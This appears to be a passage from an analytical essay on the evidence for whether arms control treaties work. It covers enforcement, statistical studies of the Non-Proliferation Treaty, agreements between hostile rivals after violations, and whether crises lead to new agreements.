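Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only feature of a treaty's design that seemed likely to make it more effective. By enforcement the researchers meant penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* gives the numbers of treaties behind this result:

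| Policy area | Treaties | With enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 |
| Environment | 5 | 2 |
| Human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security together | 28 | 0 |

In these figures, the only evidence for enforcement outside trade comes from two environmental treaties. Poirier and Hoffman nevertheless conclude that future treaties without enforcement are "unlikely to be worth their considerable effort". They may be right, but their data include no security treaties with enforcement, so the data cannot confirm that the conclusion applies to security.

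The review provides even less evidence about arms control between great powers. Only some of the 28 treaties in the last row were security treaties. The researchers included only treaties with more than two countries, so they left out every bilateral agreement between Washington and Moscow, including the hotline agreement, the 1987 missile treaty and New START. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some treaties may seem ineffective because nobody has studied them rigorously enough.

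The finding on transparency also seems to contradict Coe and Vaynman, who make monitoring central to arms control, but the two can be reconciled. A report on torture changes little if no other government will act on it, but a government that sees its rival building forbidden missiles can build its own. The threat of such a response would not count as enforcement in the review, since no treaty body imposes it. Downs and colleagues would count it, and they suspect that retaliation by individual states is often the most effective kind of enforcement.

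The studies also found larger effects when they measured from a treaty's signing than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman think negotiating and signing may influence governments more than the legal duty does. But a government may sign when it has already begun to change its policy for other reasons, which would produce the same pattern.

### The effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

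Statisticians have studied the Non-Proliferation Treaty more closely than any other arms agreement. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that 13 studies had tested whether members were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Six found that they were, and seven found mixed results or no significant link.

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for the selection effect in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They treated each country in each year as a separate case and used what was known about the country to estimate how likely it was to ratify the treaty. They then matched members with non-members that were similar in this likelihood and in other ways, and compared the two groups.

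In the imaginary treaty above, perfect matching would compare tempted members with tempted outsiders. Both have a 10% chance of pursuing a bomb, so the treaty would no longer appear to work. Fuhrmann and Lupu still found a large difference in the real data. They estimated that an outsider had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, while a member had a 1.14% chance.

CSIS considers this the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that any statistical study can settle the matter. Researchers can match countries only on what they can observe, and a government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide it. If they match a country outside the treaty that secretly wants a bomb with a member that never wanted one, they will credit the treaty with a difference that already existed. CSIS reports that such a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse the result.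 A smaller one could still mean the true effect is, say, half the estimate.

There are also few cases, and historians disagree about when some secret programmes began and ended. Reclassifying a handful of cases can change a study's conclusion. Changes of leadership complicate matters further, because a treaty that had no effect on a government that joined sincerely could still restrain a successor that regrets joining.

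The matching may understate one benefit. When a country joins, its neighbour may feel safe enough not to build a bomb. That restraint counts in the treaty's favour only if the neighbour has joined too. Otherwise it improves the record of non-members, which makes the treaty look less effective.

CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* sets out a simpler argument made by the treaty's supporters. Only North Korea has left the treaty, and no country has produced nuclear weapons while under it and its safeguards. This record is impressive, but the selection effect applies here too, since India, Pakistan and Israel never joined.

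### Hostile relations and broken agreements

Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, argue that rivals can agree to limit arms even when relations are bad, contrary to what many people believe. They contrast the 1987 missile treaty, negotiated amid tension, with the agreements of 1972 and 2002, which came when relations were better. They argue that governments do not need to trust each other as long as each thinks the other also gains from the deal.

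These examples refute the claim that friendly relations are necessary, although 1987 is a debatable choice because relations had been improving since Gorbachev took office. But they cannot show that relations make no difference. If two rivals signed six agreements in thirty hostile years and four in ten friendly ones, most of their agreements would date from hostile years, but they would still have signed twice as many per year when they were on good terms.

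Egel and Vaynman also argue that cooperation can survive a violation. The Soviet Union broke SALT II by developing a new missile and encrypting test data, and it broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk. The United States still signed the 1987 missile treaty, although the Soviet Union did not settle the complaints about these violations until 1989. Egel and Vaynman add that Syria's gas attacks did not lead many other states to use chemical weapons, and that North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not lead many others to rush to build nuclear weapons.

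In 1986 Ronald Reagan cited Soviet violations when he announced that the United States would no longer observe the limits in the SALT II arms treaty. He still signed a new treaty with the Soviet Union, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the following year. Russia's later breach of the INF Treaty did more lasting harm, because the United States withdrew and nothing replaced it. The SALT II case shows that a violation can end one agreement without preventing the next, but a few cases cannot show how often this happens.

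Egel and Vaynman want treaties to include penalties that stop short of abandoning the whole agreement. They cite the "snapback" clause in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which let the other parties restore United Nations sanctions without withdrawing. Britain, France and Germany used it to restore the sanctions in 2025. The clause made it easier to punish Iran, but the punishment did not bring Iran back into compliance.

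### Whether crises produce agreements

Evidence on whether crises lead to new agreements is limited, and recent work has added little to it. Weisiger (2024) draws on a few Cold War episodes. Vaynman's catalogue of arms agreements is much larger, but she uses it to study political upheaval, not events such as a nuclear scare or a deadly accident. Kuhn (2022) points out that even the narrower question of what helps existing agreements survive a shock has received little attention.

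Listing treaties that followed a crisis does little to show whether crises lead to treaties. If alarming incidents occurred at random about once every three years, almost half of all treaties would follow one within two years by chance. A better test would start with a list of crises and compare how often agreements followed them with how often governments reached agreements in quiet years.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 are one of the clearer cases of a crisis prompting countries to sign a treaty. Within three months, the number of countries that had signed a convention against financing terrorism rose from 42 to 131. But the United Nations had already adopted the text in 1999, and soon after the attacks the Security Council urged governments to join. Many of the new signatories took a long time to ratify it.

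A crisis may therefore help most when diplomats already have a proposal. The idea of a hotline predated the Cuban missile crisis, and work on revising the WHO's reporting rules began before SARS. But a detailed draft is not enough, since the anthrax letters of 2001 did not revive the draft inspection protocol for biological weapons.
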